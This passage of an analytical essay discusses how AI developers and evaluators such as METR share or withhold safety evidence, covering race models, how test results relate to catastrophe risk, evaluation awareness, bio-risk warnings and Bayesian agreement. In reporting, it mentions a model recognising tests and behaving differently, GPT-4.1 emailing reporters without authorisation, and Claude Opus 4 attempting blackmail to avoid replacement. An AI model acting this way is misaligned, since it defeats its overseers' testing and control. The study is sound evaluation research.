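Companies can also influence evaluators in ways the formal terms don't cover. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They told Reuters that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, and that apart from OpenAI's redactions nothing important to their conclusions was lost. But they also said that they drafted and edited the report with a fear of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. An evaluator with complete legal freedom to publish could feel the same pressure.

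### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, had different terms from the embedded arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions, including its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and state whether they depended on redacted material.

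METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 key staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal forecasts. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

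In a statement that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might therefore have reached a different view, which weakens the case for simply trusting the summary.

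Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons favour secrecy, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

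METR has not always objected to such cuts. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. But in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, after comparing the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL.

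### Can an intermediary replace direct exchange?

A pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 is the closest thing so far to a single observer of several rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, without having to show their evidence to one another. METR wrote a private report for each company and published what the companies approved. No redacted information was important to the published report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

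An independent intermediary can also make a claim more believable. Mowshowitz writes that METR's November findings led many people to expect faster progress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same, and wonders why those people hadn't believed the companies. They may have dismissed the companies' claims as cheap talk, because a company about to sell shares gains if investors think its technology is improving quickly. METR has no shares to sell, so it lacks that incentive.

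An intermediary's verdict on withheld evidence moves a sceptic less than the evidence itself would if that evidence is strong. Suppose the evidence is 50 times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not. An executive who starts at 1% should move to about 34% after seeing it. If the executive instead sees only the intermediary's alarm, and thinks the intermediary would raise one in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% where it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the executive should move to about 4%. Stronger private evidence would not raise that figure much, because the executive's doubts about the intermediary's reliability limit how much any alarm can change the estimate.

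Some of those doubts are reasonable. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A rival may also wonder whether a nonprofit founded to study AI danger is inclined to find it.

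The new embedded arrangements also stop any one person from seeing all the evidence. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. METR also has people assessing OpenAI, but under these rules they could not compare the two companies' private evidence. The isolation protects trade secrets and makes developers more willing to give evaluators access. However, it means that METR can tell each company how dangerous its own models look, but not whether a rival's private evidence should change that company's mind.

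### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Secrecy can sometimes be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

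Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The team behind can win only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. That gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own riskier project succeeds. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/*e*, and teams that discover they are almost level take almost no precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

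Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, can't discover that the race is close. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 2 | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 73% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but real developers know roughly how capable their own systems are, so their choice is between the last two rows. Openness is less safe in the first column and safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less relative to cutting corners.

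Exchange might also reduce hostility, as Felstead hopes. If two teams in the first column revealed their capabilities to each other and the contact halved their enmity, the risk would fall from 33% to about 23%. If their enmity stayed the same, the risk would rise to 42%.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption for two competing states. A lead only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. With decisiveness of 1, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning; with decisiveness of 10, it gives 99%. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is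 more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the reduced competition outweighs the cuts to safety. They recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Leading AI developers have often overtaken one another, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. That could change if AI systems start doing most of the work of improving AI, since a small lead might then grow by itself. Sharing findings like those METR published about Anthropic could therefore be useful now but become dangerous later.

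These models concern capability levels, meaning how close each competitor is to winning. Safety findings include new jailbreaks, ways to catch a model that is deceiving its testers, and training methods that turned out to make models less obedient. Sharing them need not reveal who is ahead, and it can make a given level of safety easier to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more to everyone's safety, which gives the leader in such a race a selfish reason to share its safety methods.

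Even safety findings can backfire, because competitors may respond to a safer technology by taking more chances with it. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model of states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to control its risks. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain that could prevent this, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only for certain sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

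Some facts belong to both categories. If a model can help design a biological weapon, its developer's rivals need to know so that they can test for the same danger, but they also learn from the result how capable the model is. The causes of Anthropic's faster research are an even harder case. Other developers would need to know them to judge whether their own research will speed up in the same way, but could also use that knowledge to catch up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader take fewer precautions.

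## How much a safety test can say about catastrophe

Even if a developer gave a rival all its test results, the rival would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe from them, and tests don't measure most of what determines that probability.

### From a score to a catastrophe

If a model helps novices plan a biological attack in a test, five things must be true before that help leads to a catastrophe. The model must really have the ability the test was meant to measure. That ability must carry over to ordinary use, where an attacker must also do laboratory work and obtain materials that are hard to get. Someone must try to use the model for an attack, and the safeguards must fail. The attack must then kill a huge number of people, though it could easily fail. The probability of catastrophe is the product of these five probabilities, provided each is estimated on the assumption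 that the earlier steps have happened.

Two researchers who read the same test report might fill in the steps with these invented figures:

| Step | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 90% | 90% |
| The ability carries over to real use | 80% | 40% |
| Someone tries to use it for an attack | 50% | 10% |
| The safeguards fail | 50% | 20% |
| The damage is catastrophic | 50% | 10% |
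| All five | 9% | 0.07% |

The two researchers agree about the test, and their estimates for each later step differ by at most a factor of five. But these differences multiply, so the first researcher's final estimate is 125 times the second's. If a better study convinced the second researcher that the chance of the ability carrying over is also 80%, the second researcher's final estimate would only double, to 0.14%, and the first researcher's would still be more than 60 times as high.

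Loss of control involves similar steps. A model shows a harmful tendency in a test, keeps it in real use, gets an opportunity to act on it, escapes monitoring and does irreversible damage. In their tests of OpenAI's models, Bowman and colleagues looked only at what a model tries to do when it has the chance, not at how often such chances arise in the real world or whether the attempt would succeed.

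Developers can learn about their safeguards from some tests. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic describes offering rewards to outsiders who could get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The participants found a few potentially effective methods, and the company worked out fixes. But no test of a model can show how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many of those attempts would kill on a huge scale.

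The developers' safety frameworks do little to fill in these later steps. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

### What a clean result is worth

A test's likelihood ratio depends on how many dangerous models it catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a test flags 90% of the models that have a dangerous ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. A dangerous model is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged, and a harmless model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to get a clean result. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a model had the ability would raise that estimate to 69% after a flag and lower it to less than 3% after a clean result.

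Now suppose the testers are bad at elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do, and the test flags only 40% of dangerous models. A flag would still raise the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 50%. A clean result would lower it only to about 14%, because most dangerous models would pass.

Testers can miss a model's full ability for mundane reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of an agent that can browse the web and run software for its user. While SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was testing it, the agent apparently stopped working through long series of searches and calculations and began answering after a single burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long. On part of the test, it scored lower than the older model o3. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new system was less dangerous. OpenAI treats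 all such results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, further training or more time might reveal more.

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to count. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company preferred the lower figure, reasoning that a real attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. An attacker with a laboratory could check some of them, though, so a rival might reasonably choose a figure in between.

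Agreed methods would remove some of these differences. In 2026 a ten-member network of government institutes, including those of the United States, Britain and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to improve elicitation step by step and how to choose settings and scoring rules that make results comparable. That should help developers agree on what a model can do, the first step in the table.

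### Models that recognise a test

A clean result means less if the model knew it was being tested and behaved accordingly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1.

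The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their company's older ones, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. If that trend has continued, stronger models released since then will be better still. But small gaps between companies mean little, because the scores partly depend on which model wrote the real-use transcripts. All the models tested for this effect rated Claude's transcripts the most natural.

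These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test, because the researchers asked directly. But models also notice without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of scheming tests, and Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning it in 20% of cases to 80% during its training. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Recognition can affect behaviour in ways that matter for safety, as researchers found when they strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with it.

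Suppose the test that flags 90% of dangerous models is now used to look for a harmful tendency, and that models with the tendency recognise the test 80% of the time and then always behave well. The test would catch only 18% of these models. A clean result would lower the estimated chance that a model has the tendency from 20% to about 19%. If such models recognised the test half the time, the estimate would fall to about 13%, and if they never recognised it, to less than 3%.

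These are worst cases, since a model that recognises a test need not change its behaviour. Measurements so far don't show how often recognition changes behaviour, and two developers could make very different guesses. Recognition can also produce false alarms, because a model may misbehave when it realises that a simulation has no real consequences. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results alongside a measure of how recognisable the test is. Without that measure, the same clean result could deserve less trust with each new generation of models, while missed problems become more dangerous.

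### Dangerous abilities and staged behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested does much less to undermine a positive result on ability, because a model that completes a task in a test can do it whether or not it knew about the test. The clearest recent example is in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, the most serious in its framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Engineers can check whether such a flaw exists and whether the attack works, so sceptics have little room to argue that the test was misleading.

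Some findings that a model has an ability are easier to challenge, because a model with web access may look up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out. Anthropic found that its models could get very high scores on some pathogen-analysis tasks by searching the literature or using what they had already learned in training. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping questions secret or turning off web access.

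A bigger problem in biology is that the tests are indirect. A company can let a model attack a practice computer network, but it can't let novices try to make a deadly virus, so it asks questions or has people write plans instead. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a low score on biology questions is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a high score is highly ambiguous. Being able to answer the questions is probably necessary for building a weapon, but it isn't enough. So people can agree from a high score that a model has the knowledge and still disagree about whether that knowledge is useful in practice.

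According to Ho and Berg, the sceptics' two main arguments about that second step are that laboratory work requires physical skill learned through practice, and that it needs expensive equipment that is hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Many people may also already have access to laboratories. Trials with real laboratory work would help, but they could make the risk look larger than it is by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or smaller because volunteers in a short study lack an attacker's time and determination.

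Tests of tendencies face a different objection, that the scenario produced the behaviour. In one of the 2025 conversations that Bowman and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a severe drought. It found that luxury hotels received more than 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When the fictional board tried to restore the hotels' advantage, GPT-4.1 emailed reporters. Nobody had told it to do this or said that it could. But the AI running the scenario had told GPT-4.1 to operate with full autonomy, and had then added a notice to the output of one of GPT-4.1's commands, saying that a file of press contacts had been found. Bowman and colleagues call that addition "somewhat gratuitous".

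A critic can say that almost any capable model would have emailed the reporters after such heavy hints. A defender can reply that real users also write strange instructions, and that misleading ones could make a model see wrongdoing where there is none. The same argument arises over Claude Opus 4's attempt to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, which The Stack reported in 2025.

This argument is hard to settle because the two kinds of test measure different things. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show how likely it is to do it, testers need to know how often it would happen across the situations the model will meet. Nobody has a representative sample of those situations, least of all for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Testing more staged scenarios can show that the behaviour doesn't depend on one particular detail, but not how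 common such situations are.

### Three warnings about biological weapons in 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with extra safeguards because the model might help people make biological weapons. The companies based these decisions on different evidence and described them in different words.

Anthropic acted first, in May, with Claude Opus 4. In its most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's score.

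Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. The company still judged the result close enough that it was "unable to rule out" the need for stronger protection. That was sensible because the groups were so small. The internet group's average had a margin of 13 points either way. If this measures the uncertainty in the average, the true multiple could be from about 1.7 to 5.3, a range that includes both thresholds.

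Other results were mixed. Opus 4 crossed Anthropic's warning line on one of two long virology tasks but beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the company's threshold of more than 80%. Some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic released it with filters that check requests and answers in real time, and with tighter security against theft. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections and might later remove them.

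On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as having reached High, the company's biological threshold, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to High, and that a series of small improvements could bring a model to that level even if no single improvement looked important.

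SecureBio's staff gave the agent ten extremely difficult biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version without the usual refusals. They thought it could give substantial help, especially to people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and passing potentially unsafe ones to experts for review. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it gave the reasoning version the same rating for the same stated reason.

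Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Google's framework sets alert thresholds that warn when a model is approaching a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold in certain scenarios, and that deciding whether it had reached the critical level itself needed further study. Google based this on multiple-choice questions, longer answers judged by experts, and extended probing by specialists. It added monitoring, account suspensions and blocks on dangerous answers. It also stressed that making a weapon in reality is difficult and prone to failure.

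The three statements are compatible with almost any view of the danger. Someone who saw a 5% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon and someone who saw a 60% chance could both truthfully say that the evidence was not definitive and that they could not rule it out. None of the three companies published a probability that its model had this ability, or a probability of an attack.

By 2026 the models had improved, but biology tests still gave similar results. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the main figures from April. The model scored 0.574 on a virology test where experts average 0.221. In a virology trial with people, the group using Mythos Preview scored 0.68 and the group without AI scored 0.27. The ratio was about 2.5, as it was in a different trial in 2025. Plans that people made with Mythos Preview still contained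 an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI at first wrote only that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, much as it had in biology, but later announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Developers can move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding sooner when a danger is easier to demonstrate safely.

### Why the three warnings came together

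Three companies reached similar conclusions within about three months, but how strongly this confirms that the danger was real depends on whether they reached those conclusions independently. Suppose each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that models of this generation could help novices. If the warnings were independent, the combined ratio would be 27, and someone who thought the claim 10% likely would raise that estimate to 75%. If all three came from a single source, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate would rise only to 25%.

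The companies used many of the same tests. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. The three most common were SecureBio's virology test, a set of biology research tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse, and a question set on hazardous knowledge. The major developers got the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it an example of shared evaluation, but the companies used it in different forms. Anthropic gave credit only when a model picked every correct option and no wrong one, while Google used a version with a single answer per question.

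The shared virology test can't have changed Anthropic's or OpenAI's mind. Anthropic already considered it too easy, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the extra protections, beat the experts. ChatGPT Agent scored no higher on the test than OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic changed its assessment mainly because of its own work, including the planning trial, and few companies had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial of this kind, although Ho and Berg mention one that tested Meta's Llama 3.

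The companies also relied on some of the same experts. SecureBio helped design several of Anthropic's tests and assessed ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, and Google used SecureBio's questions. Signature Science, a national security specialist, helped build Anthropic's virology tasks and led part of OpenAI's testing. Anthropic also drew on a meeting of biosecurity specialists organised by the Frontier Model Forum. If these experts share an assumption about what stops a novice, such as how much hands-on skill matters, each company will have adopted it. The experts are a more plausible source of common error than the question sets, because expert judgement carried more weight at OpenAI and counted heavily at Anthropic.

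Neither explanation accounts well for the timing. Anthropic had run the same kind of trial on Claude Sonnet 3.7 a few months earlier. Under Deloitte's updated marking scheme, the group using Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as the internet group, compared with 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic's experts and methods had changed little, so most of the increase probably came from the model. OpenAI and Google also reported gains over their previous models. Most likely, models from all three companies were improving at about the same time, and shared tests and experts influenced how close to dangerous the models seemed.

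The companies' rules probably also contributed. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection whenever the company had not established that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, even if tests had not shown that the model was dangerous. As the question sets became too easy, tests could no longer clear models, so companies with precautionary rules would have started issuing warnings at about the same time, whatever the real danger.

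Running one company's trial on another's model would help separate these explanations. Ho and Berg point out that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer this, because it mostly tested how the models tend to behave. If people wrote plans with each company's model under the same conditions, and independent biologists marked them, the results would show whether the models were equally helpful. They would not show how many people would attempt an attack.

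## Why shared evidence can bring two believers together

Suppose A, the head of one AI developer, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by some agreed date at 20%, and B, the head of another, puts it at 1%. An alarming test result comes in, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Real tests usually leave far more room for argument, but this simple case shows how much shared evidence can do when people agree on how to interpret it.

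By Bayes' rule, A moves from 20% to 43% and B from 1% to 3%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 40, but the gap in log-odds stays the same.

### How agreement builds up

More results of the same strength eventually bring A and B together, provided each result is independent of the others:

| Alarming results so far | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
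| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 8% | 61 |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 66 |
| 4 | 95% | 45% | 50 |
| 5 | 98% | 71% | 27 |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

The gap between A's and B's probabilities grows until the third result, and after five it is still wider than it was at the start. It eventually closes because A's probability can't go above 100%. The gap in log-odds stays at 3.2 throughout. So evidence that A and B interpret identically brings them to agreement only as it accumulates. The first few results, which leave the most time to act, push their estimates further apart.

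The results also have to point the same way. One alarming result followed by an equally strong reassuring one returns A to 20% and B to 1%. Tests of real models often come out mixed, as Anthropic's audits of OpenAI's o3 did in 2025. A and B could read dozens of reports like that and end up with the same estimates they started with.

The independence of the results matters just as much. Suppose the last four of five alarming results came from reruns of the first test with small changes, so that each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio for all five would be about 6 instead of 243. A would be at 61% and B at 6%, 55 points apart.

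In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who learn from the same data, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. Two people start with different probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, then watch it unfold together. If neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes the people the theorem covers as "rational (and not too opinionated)".

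The condition can hold in one direction but not the other. Suppose B is certain that a model which behaves well in every test will behave well in use, while A thinks there is a 10% chance that some model will pass every test and then turn on its users. A allows for everything B thinks possible, so B can be sure that they will end up agreeing. A can't be sure of this, because A sees a 10% chance of an event that B has ruled out. If that event happened, Bayes' rule would give B no way to respond, since odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence.

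Blackwell and Dubins also put no limit on how long merging takes. If B had started at one in a million instead of 1%, B would need thirteen independent results to pass 50%. The test results might not bear on the question at all. If A and B expect the same results whether or not a catastrophe is coming, each result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Their estimates would then merge only when the catastrophe happened or the agreed date passed without one.

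### What a rival's estimate is worth

A and B might also share only their estimates with each other. Whether that should change either person's mind depends on why the estimates differ.

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same prior can't have different probabilities for a claim if those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Probabilities are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. If A emails a probability to B and gets no reply, B may know it, but A doesn't know that B does.

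To prove this, suppose A and B share a prior, yet it is common knowledge that A estimates the risk at 20% and B estimates it at 1%.

1. List every way the world might be, with the probability that the shared prior gives it. A's private evidence leaves a group of these possible worlds that A can't tell apart. A's estimate is the share of that group, by probability, in which a catastrophe happens. B's evidence divides the same list into different groups.
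2. Because the estimates are common knowledge, there is a larger set of worlds that both people know contains the real one, and in every world in that set A would say 20% and B would say 1%. The set consists of whole groups of A's and also of whole groups of B's. Otherwise one of them would think that the real world might lie outside it.
3. A catastrophe happens in 20% of each of A's groups in the set, so it happens in 20% of the whole set.
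4. It also happens in 1% of each of B's groups, so it happens in 1% of the whole set. But a shared prior gives only one figure for one set of worlds, so the two estimates can't differ.

A rival's estimate matters because it reflects the evidence behind it. Suppose developers A and B both started with a 5% estimate of catastrophic risk, and then private tests raised A's estimate to 20% and lowered B's to 1%. Moving from 5% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and moving from 5% to 1% takes one of about 0.19. If the two sets of tests are independent, A can multiply its odds of 1 to 4 by 0.19, and B can multiply its odds of 1 to 99 by 4.75. Without revealing any transcripts or trade secrets, both arrive at 4.6%, the estimate they would have reached by reading each other's files.

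If A and B have seen exactly the same evidence and differ only in their priors, A learns nothing new about the world from B's 1% estimate and has no Bayesian reason to update. In practice, an executive who hears a rival's estimate has to guess how much of it comes from private tests and how much from the rival's prior.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson apply Aumann's reasoning to companies in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). Even if many employees are biased, a chief executive who wants the truth can treat their reports as data and correct for the biases before making an official statement. Two companies with such chief executives and a shared prior should not knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson add that if each side sees only a small chance that the other is lying or has misheard, any remaining disagreement must also be small.

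### How exchanging estimates leads to agreement

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose estimates are already common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they become so. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis showed that if two people share a prior over a finite number of possible worlds and take turns announcing their current estimates, they will agree after a finite number of turns. The process must end because the announcements keep ruling out possible worlds while the two disagree, and the number of worlds is finite.

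The example below adapts one from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). A and B want to know whether a model is dangerous, and they agree on 80 equally likely worlds. Each has run a private test with three possible outcomes.

| | B's test is unclear | B's test proves danger | B's test proves safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test gives X | 9 dangerous, 3 harmless | none | 24 harmless |
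| A's test gives Y | none | 3 dangerous | 9 harmless |
| A's test gives Z | 24 harmless | 8 dangerous | none |

Suppose A's test gives X and B's is unclear. The model is dangerous in 9 of the 36 worlds in A's row, so A says 25%. B learns nothing from this, because A would have said 25% after any of the three outcomes. B's column also has 9 dangerous worlds out of 36, so B says 25% too. A can then tell that B's test was unclear, because B would have said 100% or 0% if it had proved anything. That leaves 9 dangerous worlds out of 12, so A says 75%. B can then tell that A's test gave X, because A would have said 0% after Z, and B moves to 75% as well.

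Both believers first said 25%, and hearing each other's estimate was enough to move them to 75%. So two developers that report the same risk may still have a lot to learn from each other.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that two people can also repeat the same conflicting estimates any number of times and then suddenly agree. In the 2023 paper they prove that any finite series of stated probabilities, however erratic, could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't accept it. An outsider who hears A repeat 20% and B repeat 1% for a year therefore can't conclude that either is being irrational, or tell whether they are getting closer to agreement.

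Rival companies would have little use for a conversation that could last for centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to find that agreement takes impractically long, but in *The Complexity of Agreement* he proved that two people with a shared prior need at most on the order of 1/(*δε*²) messages to come within *ε* of each other with probability 1 − *δ*. To be 90% likely to get within 10 percentage points, they would need on the order of 1,000 messages at worst, however much each of them knows. Each message can be as short as two bits. Roughly speaking, whenever the two are likely to be at least *ε* apart, the next message is likely to move one of them by about *ε*. This can't go on for long, because estimates have to stay between 0 and 1.

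Aaronson also describes a test for whether a real argument is of this kind. Someone who has just announced an estimate should expect the other person's next estimate, on average, to equal it. If A says 20% and can confidently predict that B will answer 2% or 3%, at least one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. In a later talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) describes mathematicians who argue at a blackboard and have swapped sides five minutes later, which is how ideal reasoners should behave. People who each concede a little at a time are bargaining, so two companies whose statements slowly drift towards a midpoint may be negotiating a common position without learning anything from each other.

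### Why rivals can still disagree

The theorem is proven, and Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that a group including the startup Axiom Math has put the proof into Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. The dispute is over whether the theorem's conditions ever describe real people.

The shared prior is the condition that critics attack most. Aaronson concluded that it is the main obstacle to agreement, after showing that the length of the conversation isn't. Children who learn a religion at Sunday school aren't updating a prior over all religions that they share with every other child. Nothing in physics, biology or mathematics seems to determine a single correct prior either.

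Hanson (2006) replies in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose A traces the 20% to a first job among safety researchers, B traces the 1% to a decade in consumer software, and both agree that neither career was more likely in a world heading for catastrophe. A then has no grounds for thinking 20% is the better starting point. To keep it, A has to believe that A's own history was a better guide to the truth than B's. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most people believe something like this about themselves, even though they object when others do. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague.

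Aaronson answers that a person can understand someone else's starting point without adopting it. Hanson's argument also has a practical weakness, because it gives A and B a reason to distrust their own priors but doesn't establish which prior they should share. They could accept it completely and still disagree about whether to meet at 2% or 15%.

Reaching agreement without a shared prior can take a great deal of communication. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies people and AI systems trying to agree about tasks, but the mathematics applies to any rational parties. Its bound on the number of messages two parties need includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million states. The parties in this model also cooperate fully to find a common prior, which competitors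 may not want to do.

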